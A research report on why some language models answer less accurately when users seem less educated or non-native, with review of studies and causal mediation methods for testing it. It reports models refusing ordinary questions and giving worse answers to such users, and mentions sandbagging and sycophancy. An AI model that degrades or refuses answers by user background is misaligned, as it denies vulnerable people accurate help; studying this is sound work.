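# Testing whether a language model's estimate of user competence lowers the accuracy of its answers

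## The accuracy gap and two explanations for it

Some large language models answer fewer questions correctly when the prompt suggests that the user has little education or weak English. The user's identity should not matter when a question has a fixed answer, such as the boiling point of water, which is the same for a chemist and for someone who left school at twelve.

A *cue* is anything in the prompt that suggests the user's competence, either explicitly (a biography, a job title) or through spelling, grammar or dialect. The *accuracy gap* is the difference in the share of correct answers between prompts with low-competence cues and prompts with high-competence or neutral ones. Researchers have measured the gap several times, but explaining it is harder because a cue is also a piece of text, and a model can react to text in many ways that don't involve estimating the writer's competence.

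### The gap in models of 2024

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used the name "sandbagging" for a model's tendency to endorse misconceptions or give wrong information when the user appears less educated. (The word now more often means deliberate underperformance on a capability test.) According to Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, the 2022 experiment described users only as "very educated" or "very uneducated", used a single benchmark, tested models closed to the public and reported no baseline. Without a baseline, a gap could mean that answers are less accurate for the uneducated user or more accurate for the educated one.

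Poole-Dayan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a short first-person biography before each question without changing the question. They used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They gave the full set to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B four times each, with instructions to reply only with one of the answer choices. They scored each reply as correct, incorrect or refused, and used a run without a biography as the control.

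The earlier version of Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) includes the four main user biographies. Dr. Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy, from a small Texas town, "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei comes from a Russian village with little schooling. On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly below the control for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers. The SciQ results were less consistent. Claude's accuracy fell clearly for the less educated users. Llama 3's fell only for the less educated user who was also a non-native speaker, and only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1. GPT-4's small drops were not significant. The less educated non-native speaker fared worst overall.

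Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in much more than schooling, of course. He drops his g's and whittles wood; she plays the violin. So the MIT group also wrote matched pairs with identical hobbies and very similar language, differing in education alone, one pair from the United States and one from Iran. The percentages of correct answers in this experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues were:

| Model and benchmark | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
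|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.00 | 79.93 | 79.07 | 80.42 | 80.17 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.17 | 95.40 | 96.20 | 96.00 | 95.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.17 | 76.50 | 74.05 | 77.36 | 66.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.60 | 94.10 | 91.70 | 94.80 | 69.30 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.11 | 48.47 | 45.65 | 48.35 | 50.06 |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.70 | 67.44 | 74.27 | 76.98 | 66.03 |

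The gap is clearest in Claude, but its size varies widely between users. On SciQ, low education lowered Claude's accuracy by 25.5 points for the Iranian user and 2.4 points for the American user. GPT-4 showed no significant gap here, although its SciQ accuracy fell from 96.2% to between 93% and 94% with another set of low-education biographies.

Llama 3's results are harder to explain. Every biography in the table lowered its SciQ score by 12 to 23 points, and the score was lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Yet when Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave the same model anonymised biographies that real PhD students had written, its SciQ accuracy stayed between 89% and 91%, slightly above the control. Two descriptions of a well-educated American thus produced scores more than 20 points apart. Education cannot account for that difference because both users are well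 educated, so something else in the text must have lowered the score.

Claude's accuracy gap comes partly from refusals, which lower accuracy just as wrong answers do. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native users, compared with 3.61% in the control and 3.01% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused under 2% for everyone. For example, when asked which bombs release an unusually large share of their energy as heat, Claude correctly answered "nuclear" in the control but told a less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing explosives. The refusal rates pool several biographies, so they can't be subtracted directly from any one row of the table, but an increase of about seven points over the control looks too small to explain the whole 26-point fall for the less educated Iranian user on SciQ.

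### Later models

All three systems date from 2024. Nobody seems to have rerun the biography experiment unchanged on models from 2025 or 2026, though there are various similar experiments.

The closest study, *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B with a one-sentence identity instead of a biography. The 18 identities included high school, college and PhD. For Llama 3.3, TruthfulQA accuracy differed between identities by up to 3.8%, far less than Claude 3 Opus's worst case. Across the paper's tests, factual accuracy varied more with stated education than with religion, race, career, age or gender. The summary score averages how far each identity's result lies from the mean, in either direction, so it doesn't show whether the high-school user or the PhD got less accurate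 answers.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) described users by reading level and by authority, in ordinary English, before asking factual questions. Claude Sonnet 3 answered 40.8% of a set of biomedical questions correctly for an advanced reader and 31.0% for a beginner. On expert-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy fell from 53.8% for an advanced reader to 48.5% for a beginner, while Claude Haiku 3.5 showed no significant difference by reading level on any of five benchmarks. Accuracy was sometimes lower for users with more authority. On a set of short factual questions, Sonnet 3 scored 10.4% for a school pupil and 8.4% for a senior specialist. The study also included two 2025 models, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, but for these it varied only whether the user's interests matched the topic of the question.

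*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that five current open-weight models gave to lay and expert users. Stating any identity lengthened answers by about 45%, which shows that such models still react to who is asking. The study recorded answer length and safety warnings but not correctness, so it did not measure the accuracy gap.

The evidence for an accuracy gap is strong for some 2024 models but thin for their successors, so researchers need to show that a newer model has the gap before they try to explain it.

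### What happens inside the model

All the models above are transformers. The rival explanations differ over what happens between the prompt and the answer, so comparing them requires some technical terms.

A transformer first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common word such as "school" is usually one token; "schoolin'" usually breaks into several. For every token the model then keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, with 4,096 entries in the case of Llama 3-8B. This vector passes through a stack of *layers* (Llama 3-8B has 32). Each layer reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions, computes something from them and adds the result back in:

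h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position as it enters layer l, and u(l) is what that layer adds to it. The vector h is called the *residual stream*. Since layers only add to it, information from an early layer, such as the fact that the user left school young, can remain available to every later layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

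*Activations* are the numbers the model computes in this way while it processes one prompt. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a vector v of length one, and the dot product v · h measures how far h lies along it. One way to find a direction for some attribute is to average the activations over many prompts that have it, average them over many prompts that lack it, and subtract. The "expertise" score in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) is a projection of this kind. Nearly every profession in the test, when appended to a question it was relevant to, produced a higher score than irrelevant professions did.

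In this report, *competence estimate* means whatever a model's activations encode about how educated, expert or fluent the user is. The term does not imply that the model is aware of the user's competence or judges it. It also does not imply that the model uses the estimate, which could be present in the residual stream without affecting any answer.

### One question, two explanations

The MIT experiment included a SciQ question about which clade has the amniotic egg as a shared ancestral character. The answer is Amniota, the group that contains reptiles, birds and mammals. Claude told one less educated user, in thick mock dialect, that it had never heard of amniotic eggs and that its expertise was in fixing cars and whittling wood, which are Jimmy's hobbies.

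The *estimate explanation* is that the model encoded the user as poorly educated based on the dropped g's and the remark about schooling, and later layers used that encoding to produce a worse answer. This route from cue to competence estimate to answer is the *mediated path*.

Training could produce such a habit. Developers tune chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, following Perez, that raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so the model learns to give less accurate answers to less educated people. Some of Claude's refusals fit this account because they cite the user's background as the reason for not answering, but this is weak support, since a model's stated reason may not be the real cause.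 Zhang and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to distinguish true answers from false ones inside Llama 3.3, and its accuracy stayed at 86–87% whichever identity the prompt contained. The model therefore seems to retain its knowledge of which answers are true even when the stated identity changes the answer it gives.

According to the *wording explanation*, Jimmy's way of writing changes the answer through the *direct path*, meaning every route from cue to answer that does not pass through the model's estimate of his competence. At least three such routes are plausible.

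Unusual English may simply be harder for models to parse. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used no biographies and instead rewrote the questions in beginner's English. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-5.2 fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the imagined writer's first language, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 83.6% to between 65.8% and 69.6%. These losses are much larger than most in the biography experiments, and they occurred on newer models. However, rewriting a college-level question in a beginner's vocabulary may remove information needed to answer it, in which case part of the drop is due to the missing information. Parsing difficulty also probably doesn't fully explain the result for Jimmy, whose question about the egg was in standard English.

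Rare spellings also break into tokens that the model has seldom seen in training. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that questions in non-standard dialects had higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text) and were answered correctly less often. Singaporean English had the highest perplexity and the lowest accuracy. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar tokens matter less for strong models. Severe typos in otherwise standard English lowered GPT-5.2's MMLU score by about 5 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for beginner's English. Llama 3-8B lost about 19 points with the typos and 19 to 22 with beginner's English.

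Another explanation is imitation. A language model learns from ordinary text, where a passage tends to continue in the voice it began in, and a character like Jimmy would not know what an amniotic egg is. Claude's reply reads as if it is speaking as Jimmy more than talking down to him. Akpinar and colleagues saw the same thing when a model, told that the user was an orthodontist, declined a question about a European river because, it said, its own knowledge was of dentistry. This failure was rare, however, with 35 instances among 2,000 answers whose correctness had changed. A model can also imitate a user's voice and still answer correctly, as when Claude told Alexei, in broken English, that a chart was a bar graph. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found a further limit to imitation in 34 open-weight models on writing tasks. Their answers tended to match the organisation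 and vocabulary of the prompt, but did not copy its spelling mistakes.

None of these experiments can separate the two explanations, because almost every cue could lower accuracy in either way. Beginner's English, for example, makes a question harder to read and also marks its writer as a beginner. Even the matched biographies, which used nearly identical language, needed different words to state different schooling, and the Llama 3 results show how much changing only the biography can change a score. Both explanations may also be partly true, in proportions that differ between models.

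### What turns on the difference

Suppose an engineer finds the competence estimate in a model's activations and holds it at a neutral value while the model reads Jimmy's prompt. If the estimate causes the accuracy gap, the gap will close even though the prompt is unchanged. If the prompt's wording causes the gap, the model may address Jimmy differently but will get just as many questions wrong. In that case, the remedy might be to train the model on more varieties of English or to rewrite prompts before the model sees them.

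Zhang and colleagues deleted irrelevant identity statements from the prompt before the model answered, which cut the variation between identities on TruthfulQA by 77%. This fix is useful, but it would work under either explanation because deleting the statements removes both their wording and the model's estimate of the user's competence. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change either the estimate or the wording while keeping the other fixed. If both contribute to the accuracy gap, editing only the estimate will close part of it, and the experiment should measure how much.

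## What a mediation test measures

Editing the model's estimate of user competence while leaving the prompt unchanged is a mediation test. Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable. Epidemiologists and computer scientists settled its definitions long before anyone applied them to language models. The question "how much of the accuracy gap passes through the estimate?" can have two correct answers for the same model on the same exam, depending on the definition used.

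### The causal graph

The graph has three variables. X is the cue in the prompt, M is the competence estimate, and Y is the correctness of the answer (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays the same. The arrows from X to M and from M to Y form the mediated path. The arrow from X to Y is the direct path.

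"Straight" means only that this path bypasses M; parsing trouble, rare tokens and imitation still work through many layers of the network.

M(x) is the estimate that the model computes from cue x, and Y(x, m) is the result when the prompt contains cue x and the estimate has the value m. In an ordinary run the estimate is M(x), so the result is Y(x, M(x)). A mediation test needs runs in which the estimate differs from M(x), such as a run that combines a prompt in Jimmy's voice with the estimate that Dr. Williams's prompt would have produced.

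### Total, direct and indirect effects

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the example of a disease treated with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug is X, the aspirin is M, and recovery is Y.

The *total effect* is what happens when X changes and everything downstream changes with it. If x* is the reference condition (no drug, or expert cues) and x is the other condition (the drug, or novice cues), then

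total effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

with each term averaged over all the patients or all the questions. For a language model, this is the accuracy gap.

A direct effect is what happens when X changes and M stays as it was. *Direct* has several definitions because, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out, "remained unchanged" can mean different things. It can mean that everybody gets the same dose of aspirin, m, which the experimenter picks. This gives the *controlled direct effect*:

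controlled direct effect at m = Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)

It can also mean that each patient keeps taking whatever aspirin he or she would have taken without the drug. This gives the *natural direct effect*:

natural direct effect = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

The natural direct effect can be zero even when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a particular drug, which works for this patient only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect, with aspirin fixed at one a day, is not zero.

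For the *natural indirect effect*, the experimenter withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin that he or she would have taken while on it:

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding aspirin constant, at any dose, blocks the path through aspirin but not the drug's direct effect.

In people these quantities are very hard to measure. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that even a randomised crossover trial, in which every patient spends time on and off the drug, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If the drug and the aspirin interact, randomising both doesn't separate them either. A trial that randomises both can still show what fraction of the harm would disappear if doctors controlled the aspirin,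 which is a more practical question.

### From patients to prompts

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models by studying gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. This change in the ratio is the total effect of swapping the word.

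For M they used parts of the network, either single neurons or attention heads (which move information between token positions). To get the natural direct effect of a neuron, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". To get the natural indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it would have had for "man".

On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. Similarly, changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing every neuron. The heads' individual effects summed to roughly the effect of changing all the heads together, but the neurons' individual effects summed to far less than their joint effect. When Vig and colleagues changed one neuron at a time in the same model, the indirect effects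 summed to 4.0, whereas changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. (These numbers are proportional changes in the ratio of the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype to that of the pronoun that fits it.) An attribute that many neurons carry jointly can thus look unimportant in each neuron separately, so if an experimenter edits a small piece of the competence estimate and accuracy doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that the whole estimate has no effect on accuracy.

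M, the competence estimate, also differs from their mediators because it is defined by what it encodes rather than by its location in the model. When an experimenter changes a neuron, nobody disputes which neuron was changed, but a unit chosen as M could be the wrong one. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that classifies interpretability research by the mediators it uses, criticizes studies of mechanisms for often leaving their basic causal units undefined. Much of the work in testing the accuracy gap is showing that the chosen unit represents the competence estimate.

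### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, a model answers the same 1,000 questions in four conditions. We assume that the experimenter can set the model's estimate of user competence perfectly.

| | Expert estimate | Novice estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert cues | 80% | 77% |
| Novice cues | 78% | 74% |

Ordinary runs produce only two of the cells. Accuracy is 80% when an expert's prompt produces an expert estimate and 74% when a novice's prompt produces a novice estimate, so the total effect is 74 − 80 = −6 points. A study without access to the model's activations could measure only this total effect.

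To measure the natural direct effect, the experimenter changes the cues from an expert's to a novice's but keeps the model's estimate of competence at its expert value. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, so the direct effect, which comes only from the wording, is −2 points.

The indirect effect depends on which cues stay in the prompt. With expert cues, changing the estimate from expert to novice lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%, an effect of −3 points. With novice cues, the same change lowers it from 78% to 74%, an effect of −4 points. Pearl's formula gives −3 because it holds the cues (X) at the reference condition, which is expert. The direct effect of changing the cues while the estimate stays at expert is −2 points (80% to 78%). The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to −5 points, although the total effect is −6 points (80% to 74%).

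The missing point is the *interaction* between cues and estimate:

74 − 77 − 78 + 80 = −1

A novice estimate lowers accuracy by one point more when the cues are also a novice's. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) treats this interaction as a separate term, so the gap of −6 is the sum of −2 (direct), −3 (indirect) and −1 (interaction). Pearl's theorem has no separate interaction term. It subtracts the indirect effect of going from novice back to expert (+4) from the direct effect of going from expert to novice (−2), which gives −2 − 4 = −6.

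The "share mediated", meaning the indirect effect divided by the total, is therefore 3/6 = 50% or 4/6 = 67%. Both figures are correct, and which one a developer needs depends on which users they are concerned about. Novices would regain 4 of the 6 points if their prompts produced an expert estimate, while an expert whom the model takes for a novice loses 3 points. Jimmy's situation prompted the original question, so the 4 is more useful for most purposes.

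Pearl calls the −3 the "natural indirect effect". VanderWeele calls it the "pure indirect effect" and reserves "natural indirect effect" for the −4. Two teams could therefore get the same four accuracies from the same experiment and publish different natural indirect effects. Printing all four accuracies removes the ambiguity.

The share mediated can also be nonsensical. According to lecture slides from Queen's University (2024), it can exceed 100% or fall below zero when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, and nobody should treat it as evidence of mediation on its own. This could well happen with competence. Akpinar and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 3 slightly more accurate for a school pupil than for a senior specialist on one set of questions. Suppose a novice's wording lowered a model's accuracy by 8 points, while the model's estimate that the user was a novice raised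 it by 2 by prompting plainer and more careful answers. The gap would be 6 points and the share mediated would be −33%. Fixing the estimate at its expert value would then widen the gap to 8 points.

### Why cues and estimate might interact

This kind of interaction can occur even if awkward wording and a novice estimate have effects that simply add up in the model's scores. On a multiple-choice question, the model scores each option and picks the highest, so it answers correctly only if the correct option scores highest. Suppose the correct option leads by 1.5, and awkward wording and a novice estimate each cut that lead by 1. Either one alone leaves the correct option ahead by 0.5, but together they put it 0.5 behind, and the model picks a wrong answer.

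If the whole gap consisted of questions like this one, accuracy would be 80% in three of the four cells and 74% in the last. The direct effect and Pearl's indirect effect would both be zero, although the total effect would be −6 points. With novice cues in the prompt, the indirect effect would be the full −6, so the share mediated would be either 0% or 100%, depending on which indirect effect is used. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a medical case with the same structure, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it, and each is useless without the other.

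In a transformer, the cues and the estimate also have plenty of opportunity to interact before the model computes its final scores. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the residual stream always carries information around any component an experimenter edits. Later layers then combine the edited part with the unedited rest, usually in a nonlinear way. The researchers measured the indirect effect of every attention head in several models twice, once with each of the two prompts held fixed, and compared the rankings. On a task where the model must finish a sentence with the right one of two names, the two rankings for a mid-sized GPT-2 had a correlation of only 0.15. One head in the small GPT-2 scored 2.575, the highest of all, when measured one way and 0.294 when measured the other way.

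They also proved that the size of the interaction can't exceed the product of three things: how far the change of prompt moves the mediator, how far it moves everything that bypasses the mediator, and how sharply the later layers curve. The interaction therefore has to be small when two prompts are nearly identical. On a grammar task whose prompts differed in one word, singular or plural, the two rankings in the small GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.996. This is a good reason to prefer matched biographies to Jimmy and Dr. Williams, whose prompts differ in almost every word. The proof assumes a smooth outcome, such as a score or a probability, but correctness jumps from 0 to 1, so it would help to record the score of the correct option alongside the percentage of correct answers.

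An interaction is also informative. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object to the habit of treating it as a statistical nuisance. In the four-cell example, a negative interaction means that wording and estimate each increase the harm the other does to accuracy. A positive one would mean that their effects overlap, as when either alone can spoil an answer and adding the other does no further damage.

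### What each intervention measures

The three main ways to edit M are steering, ablation and patching. Steering adds to M, ablation removes it or fixes it at a constant, and patching replaces it with its value from another run. Each measures a different effect from the list, and confusing these effects is probably the easiest way to draw a wrong conclusion from a well-run experiment.

| Intervention | What changes | Quantity | In the invented example |
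|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | M moves to a value that the experimenter chooses; the prompt stays the same | The effect of M on accuracy for that prompt | −3 for an expert prompt, but only if the push matches the natural difference |
| Ablation | M takes the same value for every prompt | Controlled direct effect | −2 at the expert value, −3 at the novice value |
| Patching a novice estimate into an expert prompt | M takes the value from the matched prompt | Indirect effect with expert cues | −3 |
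| Patching an expert estimate into a novice prompt | M takes the value from the matched prompt | Indirect effect with novice cues | −4 |

Steering tests whether M, the model's estimate of user competence, affects Y, the accuracy of its answers. If pushing the estimate towards "novice" lowers accuracy while the prompt stays the same, the estimate can affect answers. But steering doesn't test whether X, the cue in the prompt, changes M, because the experimenter changes M directly. If Jimmy's biography moves the estimate by one unit and the experimenter moves it by ten, a 20-point drop in accuracy would be a real effect of M but almost no evidence about a 6-point gap. Steering measures the indirect effect only when the push equals M(x) − M(x*), the difference that the cues produce.

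Ablation sets the estimate to the same value for everyone, so any gap that remains must have come by the direct path. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that subtracting this remainder from the total doesn't give a causally meaningful indirect effect when the exposure and the mediator interact, because the controlled direct effect then depends on the level chosen for the mediator. In the example, fixing M at its expert value removes 4 points of the gap, and fixing it at its novice value removes 3. Fixing it at a neutral value in between would give a third result, which the table of four cells doesn't contain. Ablation yields the "proportion eliminated", which *Targeting continuity of care and polypharmacy to reduce drug–drug interaction*, a study of prescribing, reports separately from the proportion mediated.

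A smaller gap doesn't always mean more accurate answers. Fixing M at the novice value halves the gap from 6 points to 3, but only because accuracy for experts falls from 80% to 77%, while accuracy for novices stays at 74%.

Patching comes closest to measuring the natural effects. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure as three runs. In the first two, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model answer "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" makes it answer "Rome". In the third, the model reads the Colosseum prompt while the experimenter replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change. With matched novice and expert prompts, the same procedure fills in the two cells of the table that ordinary runs can't fill. The replacement has to come from the partner prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues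 note that no input produces the average activation over many prompts, so using that average doesn't define a natural effect.

### What is easier than in people

The formula for a natural effect contains a term, Y(x, M(x*)), that combines two incompatible situations. To measure it in a patient, a doctor would have to learn how much aspirin the patient takes without the drug, then return the patient to exactly the same initial state and give the drug with that amount of aspirin. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, concludes that standard experiments on people generally can't estimate natural effects. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, also says that experiments on people can in principle test controlled direct effects but not natural ones. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) says that a natural direct effect has empirical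 meaning only if somebody can say how to carry out the intervention.

For a language model, somebody can. The weights don't change between runs, and the model remembers nothing of the last prompt unless the experimenter puts it in the next one. So a researcher can run the expert prompt, save the activations, run the novice prompt on the same question and insert what was saved. As Vig and colleagues put it, the outcome for the same sentence is observable under any intervention. (If the model samples its answers at random, the researcher either switches the sampling off or averages over many answers.)

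Paired runs also let a researcher count how many answers changed in each direction, which an average doesn't show. A 3-point drop in accuracy on 1,000 questions could mean that 30 answers went from right to wrong, or that 80 did while 50 went from wrong to right. A drug trial with one outcome per patient can't distinguish between these cases.

Hidden causes are also less of a problem in a transformer than in medicine. Patients who take a lot of aspirin may be older or sicker, and a doctor may never find out which of these affected recovery. In a transformer, the answer depends on the prompt, the weights and any random sampling, and every route from prompt to answer runs through numbers that a researcher with the weights can record. The gap was clearest in Claude 3 Opus, but outsiders can't access its activations. Independent researchers therefore have to look for the effect in open-weight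 models, where the evidence for a gap is less consistent.

### What is harder

An experimenter who edits a vector inside a language model has to show that the vector represents M and nothing else, whereas a doctor who gives a patient aspirin already knows what the drug is. Recording every number in the network doesn't help identify the vector, because the numbers aren't labeled.

If the vector contains more than M, the measured indirect effect includes part of the direct effect. Suppose the experimenter patches activations from the expert prompt into the novice prompt, and these activations carry both the competence estimate and some information about dialect. If the dialect information accounts for half of the direct effect, accuracy in the invented example would rise from 74% to 79% instead of 78%, and the share mediated would be 83% instead of 67%. Vig and colleagues note that intervening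 on all the neurons at once reproduces the total effect by definition. The share mediated is then 100% for any model and any cue, even if the model has no competence estimate.

If the vector misses part of M, the test instead underestimates how much of the gap M mediates. For example, if the edit changes only half of the estimate and the rest is stored at other layers or token positions, accuracy might rise only to 76%. The experimenter would then report that a third of the gap was mediated when the true share was two thirds.

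A patch can carry more information than the experimenter intends. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes patches used on two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and then translating it. Each patch was meant to carry the result of the first step from a source prompt into a prompt with a different second step. On the antonym tasks, the patch did carry that result, but it also made the model more likely to give the source prompt's final answer, so it must also have carried either that answer or information about the source prompt's second step. On an arithmetic task, the patch may have carried only the source prompt's final answer. The intended variable in those tasks was a specific word or number. A user's competence is much vaguer, and in ordinary text it is correlated with dialect, nationality, age and subject matter. An experimenter who wants to patch competence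 alone therefore needs pairs of prompts that differ in competence and in as little else as possible.

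## Writing prompts that separate wording from inferred competence

A researcher can loosen the tie between how a question reads and what a model encodes about its writer by choosing the prompts carefully. This requires no access to activations, so it also works on closed models such as Claude 3 Opus. The table applies five designs, with invented prompts, to one question. (The answer is "lower", because air pressure falls with height.)

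| Design | Sample prompt | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | "I left school at fourteen and work on a farm. Does water boil at a higher or a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level?" | The competence estimate (mediated path) and the words of the biography | The wording of the question |
| Rewritten question | "Do water boil in more high or more low temperature on mountain than at sea?" | Both paths | The meaning, if the rewrite preserves it |
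| Attribution | "My pupil wrote this question. Please answer it: do water boil in more high or more low temperature on mountain than at sea?" | The estimate of the user, and the few words that name the writer | The errors, and so most of the direct path |
| Conflicting cues | "I am a professor of physics. Do water boil in more high or more low temperature on mountain than at sea?" | Stated competence and wording, independently of each other | One of the two in each comparison |
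| Typing noise | "Does watre boil at a hihger or a lower temperatrue on a mountian than at sea levle?" | The direct path | The estimate, if typos reveal nothing about education |

### Biographies and rewritten questions

The biography design, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues used, keeps the question the same, so misspellings or missing information in the question can't explain a drop in accuracy, but the presence of extra text can. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether the writers of Reddit posts were at fault. Any cue to the user's gender, race or age lowered accuracy by up to seven points compared with a run without one. The low-competence biography therefore needs to be compared with one of similar length that contains no information about competence. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large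 Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of control for conversations, pairing dialogues that hint at the user's identity with dialogues that have neutral filler in place of the hints.

A biography may also fail to change the model's estimate of the user's competence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models exam questions and a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate student or an expert such as a professor. Within any one model, the rate of agreement with the wrong answer varied by at most 4.4% across these levels, and the internal representations of the levels largely overlapped. If such a model were equally accurate for novices and experts, that would not show whether the estimate affects answers, because the estimate might never have changed.

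The main risk in rewriting a question is changing what it asks. One way to check is to have people answer both versions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on messages from patients, some of them rewritten in a more uncertain tone. For a message about trouble swallowing, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit after the rewrite, but the physicians' majority view was the same for both versions. For science questions, the researcher could give both versions to people who know the subject. If they also get fewer of the rewritten questions right, the rewrite has probably lost information.

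### Attribution and conflicting cues

In the attribution design, the prompt contains the same errors whether the user presents them as their own or as a pupil's. The closest evidence concerns opinions. Wang and colleagues introduced the same wrong answer with either "I believe" or "They believe", and the first-person version consistently led to more agreement. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) has a longer set of such templates, which attribute an answer to an expert user, to a user without related expertise or to ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have attributed a badly written question to different people and measured whether the model answered it correctly.

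The design has some weaknesses. "My pupil" identifies the user as a teacher, as intended, but it also suggests a school-level question. Repeating the experiment with "my colleague" or "a stranger" would show how much the results depend on that word. A model may also encode the competence of whoever wrote the text, regardless of who sends it, in which case changing the attribution would hardly affect what the model encodes.

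With conflicting cues, the researcher crosses two levels of stated competence with two kinds of wording, which makes four prompts per question. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, did something close to this. They collected over 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English, then told each model, truthfully or falsely, which kind of speaker it was dealing with. On tasks with an objective answer, the percentages correct were:

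| Model | Native writer, labelled native | Native writer, labelled non-native | Non-native writer, labelled native | Non-native writer, labelled non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 83 | 83 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku | 87 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88 | 63 | 87 | 63 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 | 83 | 83 | 82 |

The label "non-native" lowered Sonnet's score by 24 or 25 points, whereas who actually wrote the prompt changed it by at most one point. The label made no difference to GPT-4o's score.

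Sonnet's result may be weaker support for the estimate explanation than it looks, because the label was part of an instruction. Reusens and colleagues asked the model to respond as if it were interacting with a non-native speaker, and Sonnet answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. To count as correct, an answer also had to follow the task's instructions or be clear enough for automatic scoring. An unknown part of the 25 points may therefore come from the format or language of the answers. A cleaner test would state the user's background as a fact and give no instruction about it. The small effect of the writer is unsurprising, since most of the writers rated their own English at the two highest levels of the European scale.

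Stating the user's title in the prompt wouldn't hold the model's estimate of competence fixed. If a self-described professor makes many spelling errors, the model might estimate their competence as somewhere between a professor's and a beginner's. Comparing that prompt with an error-free one from a professor would isolate the direct effect of the errors on accuracy only if the title completely outweighed the spelling in the model's estimate.

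### Typing noise

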